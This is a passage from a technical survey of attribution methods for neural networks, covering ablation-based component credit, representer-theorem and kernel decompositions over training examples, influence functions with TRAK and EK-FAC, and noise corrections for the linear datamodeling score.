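COAR was fitted to 100,000 random ablations of ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters. On new ablations of 5% of the filters, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing each filter alone. On a smaller network, COAR's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test removed 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

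A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear function of the forecasts explains about 42% of the variance in the output. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, so it would be the same if every forecast were twice as large as it should be.

The share of components removed also affects the credit. If either of two equal units is enough to produce an output of 1, the regression gives each a credit of about 0.05 when 5% of units are removed at a time, and 0.5 when half are removed. Analysts should report this share with their results.

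Shah and colleagues used the contributions to choose which filters to delete. Removing eight filters from ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. The researchers had also planted a blue square in another network's training images so that the square would trigger wrong answers. Removing 25 filters from that network raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

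A newer method groups neurons that contribute together. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) first computed the contribution of each channel (the outputs of one filter across an image) to the highest logit. They used integrated gradients, which average the derivative of the output along a path from a baseline. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions for 50,000 images, whereas most earlier work had used activations. Each resulting *mode* is a set of channels that tend to raise the output together.

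In ResNet-50, removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders, with little effect on most other classes. The channels were chosen from the two modes most closely associated with black widows. When only those channels were kept, the network could recognize little besides black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, using modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than using modes based on activations. Ablations were less effective in a vision transformer, although contributions again worked better than activations.

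These experiments show that the method finds channels a class depends on. They don't test whether the size of a contribution predicts the size of the effect, which COAR's held-out ablations do. The modes also use only positive contributions, so they omit channels that count against a class.

### The value that replaces an activation

The effect that an ablation measures depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the input of interest, 2.5 on average and 0.5 on a contrasting input, and later layers add its activation directly to the logit. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the logit by 3, replacing it with the average lowers the logit by 0.5, and replacing it with the value from the contrasting input lowers the logit by 2.5.

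| Replacement value | Question | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the neuron's whole activation add? | 3 |
| Average | What does its departure from the average add? | 0.5 |
| Value on the contrasting input | What does the difference between the two inputs add? | 2.5 |

All three answers are correct, and Marks and colleagues used each of these values. They found circuits using values from contrasting sentences, such as one with "teachers" in place of "teacher", and tested the circuits using averages. They used zero when they had only a single input.

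A replacement value can be misleading if nothing like it occurred in training. Suppose a neuron's activation h is always between 2 and 3 on the training data. One network outputs h, and another outputs h + 5 × max(0, 2 − h). The two networks give identical outputs on all the training data. But on an input where h is 3, setting h to zero lowers the first network's output from 3 to 0 and raises the second's from 3 to 10. The ablation results differ because the training data did not constrain the outputs at h = 0.

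Averages don't always avoid this problem. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its average of 5 never occurs. Shah and colleagues likewise caution that setting a component to zero doesn't truly remove it. Doing so shifts later activations to unusual values, and COAR predicts the model's response to that shift.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues propose that an attribution should count as faithful only if it meets two conditions, for a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance ξ:

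- *Agreement*, as defined earlier: |observed change in the logit − forecast change| ≤ ξ.
- *Validity*: the network's training included these interventions or explicitly prepared the network for them.

An attribution can meet one condition and fail the other. In the two-network example, someone who knew the second formula could predict the rise of 7 exactly, but the intervention would still be invalid.

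Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, shows how training can make it valid to test attributions by removing words. It learned to reconstruct text in which masks replaced a random share of the words, from almost none to all of them, so masking one word or many gives it a kind of input it was trained on. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues require edits to stay within the range of activations the model has already produced or to use sampled values. The attributed contributions match the effects of these edits exactly because only a linear layer follows the concepts, but this match doesn't show how earlier layers produced them.

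Validity is hard to establish for a network that someone else trained. Replacement values from other real inputs are a reasonable substitute, but they may still create combinations that never occurred in training. A strict validity requirement would disqualify most of the ablation results above. This seems too severe, because a finding that holds for several replacement values is unlikely to depend on one unusual state.

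Training a model on inputs with missing words can also change what an ablation measures. The model may learn to infer a masked word from the others, so even a valid intervention can make interchangeable words look unimportant.

### A test sequence

An analyst can run these checks in sequence, and should first write down the output, the units, the replacement value and the acceptable error.

1. *Hold out interventions.* Use some interventions to fit the credit and choose the threshold, and others to test the forecasts. Report the size of the errors as well as the correlation, and compare them with a forecast of no change. Include full removals as well as small adjustments.
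2. *Vary the replacement value.* Repeat the test with zero, the average and values from other inputs, and recompute the forecast each time. If a unit's effect changes sign, report the results separately instead of giving a single contribution.
3. *Vary the threshold.* Report how much of the output the remaining units explain at each level, with and without the error nodes. In a graph, also state how much influence starts at error nodes.
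4. *Remove groups.* Test pairs and larger sets, including units that seem interchangeable. Let attention patterns change in at least some of these tests.
5. *Compare with random units.* Remove equally many random units with similar activations. For a learned dictionary, also run the whole procedure on one with random directions. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If the random dictionary forecasts interventions equally well, the test gives no evidence that the learned features are special.

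## Decomposing a prediction over training examples

Neurons and features take part in computing each prediction, so an analyst can change them and rerun the network. Training examples affect a prediction only through the weights that the network learned from them. To divide a prediction among its training examples, an analyst therefore has to trace the weights back to the examples. (SimplEx skips this step because it uses examples only as reference points for a latent vector.)

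### The representer theorem

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows how to decompose a prediction over training examples for the last layer. The method requires *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

Let w be the last layer's weights for one class, hᵢ the latent vector of training example i, and Lᵢ the loss on that example. With n examples and weight decay of strength λ, training minimizes

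(1/n) Σ Lᵢ + λ‖w‖²

Once training has converged, the gradient of this expression with respect to w is zero. Since the logit is w · hᵢ, the chain rule gives gᵢhᵢ as the gradient of Lᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. Therefore

(1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢ + 2λw = 0

and solving for w gives

w = Σ αᵢhᵢ, where αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

For a new input with latent vector h, the logit is then w · h = Σ αᵢ(hᵢ · h), and each term is the contribution of one training example. (If the last layer has a bias without weight decay, the bias remains as a separate term, and the coefficients for each class sum to zero.)

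With the usual cross-entropy loss, −gᵢ is 1 − p for examples of the class and −p for all others, where p is the probability the network assigns to the class. A training example that resembles the new input therefore raises the logit of its own class and lowers the logits of the others.

Yeh and colleagues found the negative contributions especially informative. One of their networks mistook 12 of 181 antelope photographs for deer. For all 12, the training examples that counted most against "antelope" included the same four images. Each showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant.

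The size of αᵢ depends only on how badly the network fits example i, so sorting the training set by this number can reveal wrong labels. To test this, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images. Checking images in order of their coefficients found about as many wrong labels as checking them in order of influence function scores, and both found more than checking in random order.

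### Other coefficients for the same weights

The equation w = Σ αᵢhᵢ has many solutions if there are more training examples than latent dimensions. With 50,000 examples and 512-dimensional latent vectors, the coefficients for each class have at least 50,000 − 512 = 49,488 null directions. Moving the coefficients along a null direction leaves the weights unchanged, whereas in SimplEx it preserves only the reconstruction of one target. All solutions therefore give the same logits for every input, so no test of the network's outputs can distinguish them.

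The theorem still selects one solution because its formula uses the loss as well as the weights. At the end of training, each example pulls the weights in some direction, and weight decay balances the sum of these pulls. The coefficient αᵢ measures the strength of example i's pull. Choosing this solution is a reasonable convention, but others are possible.

A small example has three training inputs, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), with target outputs of 1, 2 and 6. Because C = A + B, the output for C must be the sum of the outputs for A and B, so no weights can fit all three targets. If the loss is half the squared error, αᵢ is the remaining error (target minus output) divided by 2λn. The table shows the credits for a new input at (1, 1).

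| Weight decay, 2λn | Learned weights | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.625, 2.125) | −0.625 | −0.125 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | (1.96, 2.87) | −9.65 | −8.74 | 23.23 | 4.84 |
| 0.01 | (2.00, 2.99) | −99.66 | −98.67 | 203.32 | 4.98 |

In the first row, the coefficients of A, B and C are −0.625, −0.125 and 2.25. Adding 0.625 to the coefficients of A and B and subtracting it from C's leaves the weights unchanged but gives A no credit. The minimum-norm rule would give A a credit of 0.375.

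The credits also depend strongly on weight decay. Between the second and third rows, the output changes by 3%, but the credits grow about tenfold. As λ shrinks, the errors on the three examples approach −1, −1 and 1, but the formula divides them by a number that approaches zero. The same happens in a classifier whose last layer can't fit all the training labels. An analyst should therefore report λ with the credits and interpret their absolute size cautiously.

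### What happens without full convergence

The theorem holds at any point where the gradient is zero, even if that point isn't the best solution, but training usually stops before reaching one. If the gradient with respect to w is r instead of zero, the formula rebuilds w − r/(2λ) instead of w. With λ = 0.00001, a gradient of length 0.001 shifts the rebuilt weights by 50.

Crabbé and colleagues found large errors in the representer method when they compared it with SimplEx. They used R² to measure how closely the method's credits added up to the network's outputs. Always guessing the average output would score 0, while the credits scored about −7 for handwritten digits and about −66 million for cancer patients.

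They propose two explanations. They summed over only a sample of the training set (1,000 of 60,000 images and 100 of 35,700 patients), although the theorem requires every example. They also doubt that the gradient was zero, because training rarely brings a deep network to a point where it is.

The formula divides errors from both sources by 2λ. The cancer network's λ was 10,000 times smaller than the digit network's, so the same size error in the average gradient would have 100 million times the effect on the squared error. This may explain why the cancer result was so much worse. Another possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. Both networks used it just before the last layer, and a network that has converged with dropout generally doesn't have a zero gradient once dropout is turned off.

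The method works much better when its conditions hold. Yeh and colleagues recommend training the last layer further with a more precise optimizer, which is fast because the earlier layers stay fixed. If the network was trained without weight decay, they fit a new last layer, with weight decay, to reproduce the original network's outputs. On a standard image classifier, this took less than a minute, and the probabilities rebuilt from the credits had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual probabilities.

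With the new last layer, however, the coefficients measure the difference between the new and original networks' outputs on each training example, and the example's label no longer appears in the formula. Before interpreting the credits from either version, an analyst should compare Σ αᵢhᵢ over the whole training set with w.

### When support-vector coefficients are unique

A *support vector machine* is a linear classifier with a similar decomposition. Its weights are a weighted sum of training examples, many of which have a coefficient of exactly zero. Those with nonzero coefficients are the *support vectors*. An analyst can train such a classifier on a network's latent vectors and divide the classifier's output among the support vectors.

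Bach (2009), in *High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning*, gives two conditions that each make the coefficients unique. One is that the *kernel matrix*, which contains the similarity of every pair of training examples, is invertible. If similarity is a dot product of latent vectors, the matrix can't be invertible when there are more examples than dimensions. The other is that the loss's Fenchel conjugate is strictly convex, which roughly means that the loss has no kinks.

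The coefficients come from the derivative of the loss, which isn't defined at a kink. Logistic and squared-error losses are smooth, so their coefficients are unique. The standard support vector machine uses the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the output and y is 1 or −1. This loss has a kink where ys = 1.

Suppose a classifier is trained on three positive examples at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) and three negative ones at (−1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). If weight decay is weak enough, it learns the weights (1, 0), and all six examples lie exactly at the kink of the hinge loss. These weights can be written as a weighted sum of the two middle examples alone, with coefficients of ½ and −½, or of the four outer examples, with coefficients of ¼ and −¼. Squaring the hinge loss removes the kink, and all six examples then get coefficients of equal size.

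In this example, the weights are unique but the coefficients aren't. Burges and Crisp (1999) note in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that neither kind of uniqueness implies the other.

An analyst can check whether a particular classifier trained with the hinge loss has unique coefficients by looking at the examples at the kink. All other coefficients are fixed, either at zero or at the maximum that the weight decay allows. If the examples at the kink are affinely independent, their coefficients are unique too, by the same argument as for SimplEx.

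Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, applied these methods to a network that recognizes individual gorillas. They trained linear classifiers to predict a gorilla's sex from the network's latent vectors, and used the coefficients to identify the images that shaped the result. These were the support vectors for a support vector machine, and the smallest set of images that accounted for 90% of the total credit for logistic regression.

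Young adult males, called blackbacks, were about four times as common among these images as in the training data. Blackbacks can be hard to tell from adult females, so they lie near the boundary between the classes, where coefficients tend to be large. The same ten gorillas were the most overrepresented for both types of classifier.

But changing the regularization strength also changed which images shaped the classifier, although it hardly affected accuracy. In the second half of the network, accuracy on unseen gorillas changed by an average of 0.008, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each classifier has a unique set of logistic coefficients, but many classifiers with different coefficients are almost equally good.

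Accuracy also didn't depend much on any one gorilla, even one with large credit. Removing all images of one gorilla and retraining the classifier changed accuracy by at most 0.016, and removing some of the gorillas with the most credit improved it.

### Axioms for credit to training examples

In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) ask which ways of crediting training examples satisfy six properties. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the output, as Shapley values do. *Self-explanation* requires that an example with no credit for its own prediction get none for any other. *Symmetric zero* requires that if example A gets no credit for example B's prediction, B get none for A's, provided that both get credit for their own. *Symmetric cycle* requires that multiplying the credits around any loop of examples give the same result in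 both directions. *Continuity* requires that a tiny change in the input cause only a tiny change in the credits. *Irreducibility* requires that, for any set of training examples, the table of their credits for one another's predictions have a determinant of at least zero.

Their theorem states that the five listed properties hold exactly when the credit has the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where the coefficient αᵢ depends only on the training example and K is a *kernel*, a measure of similarity that behaves like a dot product. The representer theorem gives credits of this form, with the dot product of latent vectors as the kernel.

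The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. Irreducibility also applies to sets containing a single example, so it requires each example's credit for its own prediction to be at least zero. The form αᵢK(xᵢ, x) therefore satisfies the axiom only if no example that receives credit has a negative coefficient, as A and B have in the table.

These properties leave open both the kernel and the coefficients, so unlike Shapley's axioms, they don't determine a single attribution. For example, the kernel could compare two examples' latent vectors, or how the network's outputs for them respond to changes in all its parameters. These two kernels can rank the same training examples differently.

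Choosing a kernel and requiring efficiency still doesn't determine the coefficients. Tsai and colleagues prove that adding any null direction of the kernel matrix to the coefficients leaves the output unchanged for every input. They choose among the possible coefficients by using the derivative of the loss, as the representer theorem does. There may also be no weighted sum of the chosen similarities that equals the network's output, so efficiency can't hold exactly. In that case, they attribute the output of the closest approximation they can fit.

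### Adding up credit during training

A null direction is a problem only if an analyst has to infer the coefficients from the final weights. Recording how each example changes the weights during training makes that inference unnecessary, much as recording each attention head's output makes it unnecessary to infer that output from the sum of all heads' outputs.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derives such a decomposition. Suppose training moves all the network's parameters θ continuously in the direction that reduces the total loss. In a short time dt, example i moves the parameters by −gᵢ∇f(xᵢ)dt, where f is the output and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This movement changes the output for a new input x by

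−gᵢ (∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(x)) dt

The dot product is large if the same parameter changes would raise both outputs. Adding up all the changes from the start of training to the end gives

final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ (∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(x)) dt

Each integral, with its minus sign, is one training example's credit. If training uses small batches, an example receives credit only from the steps that included it. Weight decay adds a separate term that is not credited to any example.

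Domingos calls the integral of the dot product alone the *path kernel* and writes each credit as this kernel times a coefficient. These coefficients depend on x, whereas those in an ordinary kernel machine are the same for all inputs. This weakens the title's comparison to kernel machines but doesn't affect the decomposition, which uses only the product of the coefficient and the kernel.

The credits are unique for one training run but depend on the details of the run. Suppose a model's output is its single parameter, which starts at zero. The training set contains two identical examples, A and B, with a target of 1. Training alternates between them, and each step removes half the remaining error. A's first step adds 0.5, B's adds 0.25, A's next step adds 0.125, and so on. A gets credit for ⅔ of the final output and B for ⅓, only because A came first.

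Weight decay also makes the credits depend on the length of training. After a network converges, its weights stop changing because the examples' gradients and the weight decay cancel out. But the integrals keep growing, and the weight-decay term grows in the opposite direction. If only the last layer is still training, each example's credit grows at a rate proportional to its representer contribution. Doubling the training time could therefore make the credits much larger for the same prediction.

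Recording every step takes a lot of computing resources, so a common shortcut called TracIn saves the network at a few checkpoints, computes the dot products there, and multiplies them by the learning rate and the loss derivative. Its sums are usually approximate.

### From continuous training to real optimizers

Real training moves the parameters in separate steps, and the gradient of the output can change during each one. Suppose the output is θ² and a step moves θ from 1 to 1.5. The output rises from 1 to 2.25, an increase of 1.25. But the gradient at the start is 2, and multiplying it by the change in θ gives an increase of only 2 × 0.5 = 1.

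Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove this error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They use the training examples' gradients from the start of the step, because those gradients determined the step. For the new input, they average the gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. In the example, the average gradient is 2.5, and 2.5 × 0.5 gives exactly 1.25. This works for any differentiable network, because integrating the output's gradient along that line gives the total change in the output.

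They also show that the result reduces to a single kernel machine under two conditions. First, the loss derivative for each example must stay constant throughout training, which is true of cross-entropy if the outputs are log-probabilities but not if they are logits. Second, the initial output must be the same for every input, which they ensure by starting with zeros in the last layer. Neither condition is necessary for an attribution, because an analyst can still sum the credits over steps and report the initial output separately.

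Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extend the exact method to AdamW, the optimizer behind many current language models. AdamW differs from plain gradient descent in three ways that affect the credits:

- It follows a running average of past gradients. An example's gradient therefore keeps moving the parameters after its batch has passed, and the example gets credit for these later movements.
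- It divides each parameter's movement by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The method treats this estimate as given, although every example in earlier batches helped determine it.
- It applies weight decay separately from the gradients, so the decomposition has a separate weight-decay term at each step.

They tested the decomposition on two image classifiers and a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. When they averaged the new input's gradient over 10 points per step, the sums reproduced more than 99% of the image classifiers' decisions but only 75% of the transformer's. With 100 points, the sums reproduced every decision of all three networks.

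Late in the transformer's training, the weight-decay term became more important than the training data. Leaving out this term would have given a misleading account of the predictions, even if each example's credit was correct.

A complete decomposition has one number for each combination of step, parameter, training example and output, which is far too many to store for a large network. Eichin and colleagues therefore add up the numbers as they go or use only some of the steps. For one image classifier, about 60% of the steps were enough for accurate predictions.

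They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had only 37 saved checkpoints, so they drew a new batch of text and simulated one update from each checkpoint. The scores matched the resulting changes in loss almost exactly. This shows that the calculation works at that scale, but the test didn't measure the contribution of the text EuroLLM actually trained on.

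Contributions that sum exactly to a prediction also don't show what the model would have predicted if an example had been left out of training. Removing the example would change the path of training, and with it the gradients of all the other examples. Eichin and colleagues say their method is not designed for causal explanations.

### Influence functions

*Influence functions* don't divide up the output. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

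Suppose we add ε times the loss of example i to the training objective. At the new optimum, the gradient is again zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇Lᵢ = 0

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives, also called the *Hessian*, here for the whole training objective, including any weight decay. The parameters therefore change at the rate −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ, and the output for a new input x changes at the rate

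−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

In an average over n examples, each example has a weight of 1/n. The rate at which the output changes with an example's weight, multiplied by 1/n, therefore estimates how much that example adds to the output compared with leaving it out.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A training example's gradient moves the parameters only a little in a direction of high curvature, because the change would quickly raise the loss on other examples, but it can move them far in a flat direction.

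For the new input (1, 1) and the three training examples A, B and C, with 2λn = 1, the methods give these credits:

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer theorem | −0.625 | −0.125 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Influence function | −0.16 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Actual removal and retraining | −0.25 | −0.05 | 2.25 | 1.95 |

Only the representer credits add up to the output of 3.75. The influence estimates are closer to the actual effects of removal but still too small, because removing one of three examples is a large change. Removing one of thousands changes a simple model like this much less, so the estimate is usually more accurate. Influence estimates are also less sensitive to weight decay than representer credits are. When 2λn falls from 0.1 to 0.01, C's estimated influence changes only from 0.75 to 0.68, while its representer credit rises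 from 23 to 203.

Tsai and colleagues show that influence functions also have the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x), with a kernel that contains the inverse Hessian. An analyst therefore can't use the five properties in their theorem to decide whether to divide the output among training examples or estimate the effect of removing them.

Many studies measure influence on the loss of a new input rather than on its logit. This causes problems when the network is very confident, because the loss is then almost flat. Yeh and colleagues found that for over 30% of the images they tested, every training example had an influence of exactly zero. An analyst who wants to explain a logit should use the gradient of the new input's logit in the formula.

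### Damping

The formula requires an invertible Hessian, but a neural network's Hessian is often singular or nearly so. Some parameter changes can leave every training output the same, so the loss has no curvature in those directions. Other directions may have negative curvature if training hasn't reached a minimum.

The usual remedy is *damping*, which replaces H with H + δI for some positive number δ, much as ridge adds λ₂I to UᵀU. Along a direction with curvature c, the formula then divides by c + δ instead of c. With δ = 0.1, the effects are:

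| Curvature | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | Undefined | 10 |

If the Hessian has negative curvature, the analyst must either make δ larger than the absolute value of the most negative curvature or replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has none. The most common replacement is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters.

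Damping changes what the estimate measures. Adding a penalty of (δ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the objective, where θ* are the trained parameters, gives the same formula as damping. The damped estimate therefore describes what would happen if the example's weight changed but the parameters had to stay close to their trained values.

Damping, which adds a constant δ to each curvature, can change the ranking of the examples. Suppose one training example affects a prediction through a direction with curvature 1, and the product of the two gradients along it is 1. Another acts through a direction with curvature 0.01, where the product is 0.05. Without damping, their influences are 1 and 5. With δ = 0.1, they are 0.91 and 0.45, which reverses the order. An analyst should report δ and check whether the most influential examples stay the same at several values.

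### TRAK and EK-FAC

Computing the Hessian directly is impractical for all but the smallest networks. One of the image classifiers that Tsai and colleagues studied had only about 95,000 parameters, but its Hessian would have about 9 billion entries. TRAK and EK-FAC are two widely used ways to approximate the calculation.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023. It treats the network as a linear model in which the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters serves as each example's list of features. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct class. The method has four steps:

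1. Compute the gradient of the output for every training example and for the new input.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix to compress it to, say, a few thousand numbers. Random projections approximately preserve dot products.
3. Apply an influence formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. If Φ contains those of the training examples as rows and φ is that of the new input, the score of example i is φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the example's correct label.
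4. Repeat this with several independently trained networks and average the results.

The compressed matrix ΦᵀΦ is small and usually invertible if there are more training examples than compressed dimensions. The number of dimensions limits which directions can affect the score, so it influences the result much as damping does. Averaging over several trained networks reduces the effect of random choices in training, but the scores then describe a typical network trained this way rather than the particular network that made the prediction.

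Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) keeps all the parameters but simplifies the curvature matrix. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is a product of the layer's inputs and the derivatives at its outputs. EK-FAC summarizes each of these in its own small matrix and combines the two matrices as if the inputs and derivatives varied independently.

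For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The eigenvectors of the small matrices give a set of directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence. Inverting the matrix then only requires adding the damping to each curvature and dividing by the result.

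EK-FAC can estimate influences for a single trained network, including a large language model. But many of the measured curvatures are often close to zero, so the choice of damping can determine which training examples appear most influential.

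## Testing training-example credit by retraining

Influence functions, TRAK and EK-FAC only estimate how a prediction would change if the training data changed. The direct way to check them is to change the training data, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes as estimated.

Researchers most often do this with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK. The procedure has five steps:

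1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of it.
2. Train a network on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average the outputs for a new input.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the averages from step 2 and the sums from step 3.
5. Do the same for many new inputs, using the same retrained networks, and average the correlations.

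For example, suppose the scores in four subsets sum to 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the average outputs are 1.2, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.3. The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect prediction of the ranking would give a correlation of 1, and an uninformative one would give about 0.

### Retraining noise

The measured linear datamodeling score (LDS) is usually too low. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) identifies three reasons: random variation between retrained networks, random variation in the attribution method, and too few training subsets.

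Let F(S) be the output for subset S averaged over all possible seeds, and let G(S) be the sum of the attribution scores. A single retraining gives F(S) plus noise. If F has variance σ_F² across subsets and the noise has variance σ_ε², the average over R seeds has variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it doesn't affect the covariance of G with the output. It only increases the denominator of the correlation:

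Cov(G, F) / (σ_G √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)) = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Here ρ is the correlation without noise, and λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for a ResNet-9 classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), BERT judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and GPT-2 predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The table shows what a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would become at the median ratio for each task.

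| Task | Median λ | One seed | Two seeds | Five seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

For CIFAR-10, the calculation gives 0.50/√4.43 ≈ 0.24 with one seed and 0.50/√1.686 ≈ 0.39 with five. Even a perfect attribution would reach only 0.48 with one seed. The noise is probably larger on CIFAR-10 because those networks start from random weights, while the BERT runs all start from one pretrained model, as do the GPT-2 runs.

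For a given input, the noise reduces every method's correlation by the same factor, so comparing two methods on the same retrained networks is mostly fair. Comparing scores from studies that used different numbers of seeds is not.

Correcting for the noise requires at least two seeds per subset. The variance among networks trained on the same subset is an estimate of σ_ε². Subtracting σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of σ_F², which replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.715 and networks trained on the same subset have a variance of 3.43. Then σ_F² is 2.715 − 3.43/2 = 1, and multiplying the uncorrected correlation of 0.30 by √2.715 recovers about 0.50.

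Without the correction, the only remedy is to use more seeds, which leaves fewer subsets for the same number of retrainings. According to error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about eight times as many retrainings without the correction, even with the best balance of seeds and subsets, and four times as many with it.

The last step converts ρ to a rank correlation, which the LDS uses. If G and F follow a joint normal distribution, the rank correlation is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), so a ρ of 0.50 gives a rank correlation of 0.48. The outputs on QNLI and WikiText-2 were not normally distributed, but the formula's average error across 220 settings was below 0.006.

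To test the method, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 8,000 times each (400 subsets with 20 seeds each). They used separate seeds for the estimates and the reference values. Estimating the usual five-seed score from two seeds took a fifth to a half as many retrainings to reach the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without it.

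The correction becomes unstable when the noise is much larger than the signal, so their implementation keeps the estimate of σ_F² at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This floor leaves some bias when λ/R is above 3.

### Noise in the method and too few subsets

Attribution scores can also change from run to run, for example because TRAK uses random projections or because the analyst computes gradients from a different trained network. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and nearly the same formula describes the gain. Vary and colleagues used it with two runs to forecast how averages of many runs would score. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on all three tasks, although the forecast for TRAK with one network per run on CIFAR-10 needed five runs instead of two.

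Retraining noise is a flaw in the test, so an analyst should always correct for it, but noise in the attribution method affects the credits users receive. Anyone who plans to compute the credits only once should report the score for a single run and use the forecast to decide whether averaging is worth the extra computation.

The third error comes from computing a rank correlation on a small sample. With M subsets, its average bias is

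3(τ − ρ_s) / (M + 1)

where ρ_s is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ_s is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The measured rank correlation then averages 0.39 with four subsets and 0.47 with 32. Averaging over thousands of inputs doesn't help, because the bias has the same direction for nearly all of them.

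A formula from 1948 removes this bias by combining the two sample correlations:

((M + 1)ρ̂_s − 3τ̂) / (M − 2)

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction estimated TRAK's LDS as accurately as 96 did without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%, but that was the error of an average over 2,000 images, with 40 networks per subset. Four subsets are far too few for a single input. In the opening example, the formula turns 0.8 into a perfect score, (5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.67)/2 = 1, although the order is imperfect.

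### Why a good score may not validate one example's credit

An LDS is an average of correlations over inputs, so a score of 0.45 could mean that the correlation is about 0.45 for every input, or that it is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest. An analyst explaining one prediction should look at the correlation for that input, using enough subsets to estimate it.

Even a high correlation for the right input is little evidence that the attribution for any single training example is correct. Suppose 50,000 examples have additive effects of the same size, half of them positive and half negative. An attribution that gave one example the wrong sign would still have a correlation of 0.99996 with the true effects of random subsets. With 1,000 wrong signs, split evenly between positive and negative examples, the correlation would be 0.96.

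The LDS also stays the same if a constant is added to every example's credit or if all the credits are doubled. Every subset has the same number of examples, so adding a constant raises all the sums equally and leaves their order unchanged. An example that counted against the prediction could then appear to support it. The test therefore can't validate the sign or size of a credit, only differences between credits.

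Finally, the LDS tests attributions against the average network trained on a given subset, but an analyst often wants to explain a particular network. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the LDS is therefore a poor match for methods such as TracIn, which follow a single training run. A single network can differ greatly from the average. With λ = 3.43, the seed accounts for 77% of the variance in the output of a single network trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and the choice of images accounts for 23%.

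### Joint effects that individual credits cannot show

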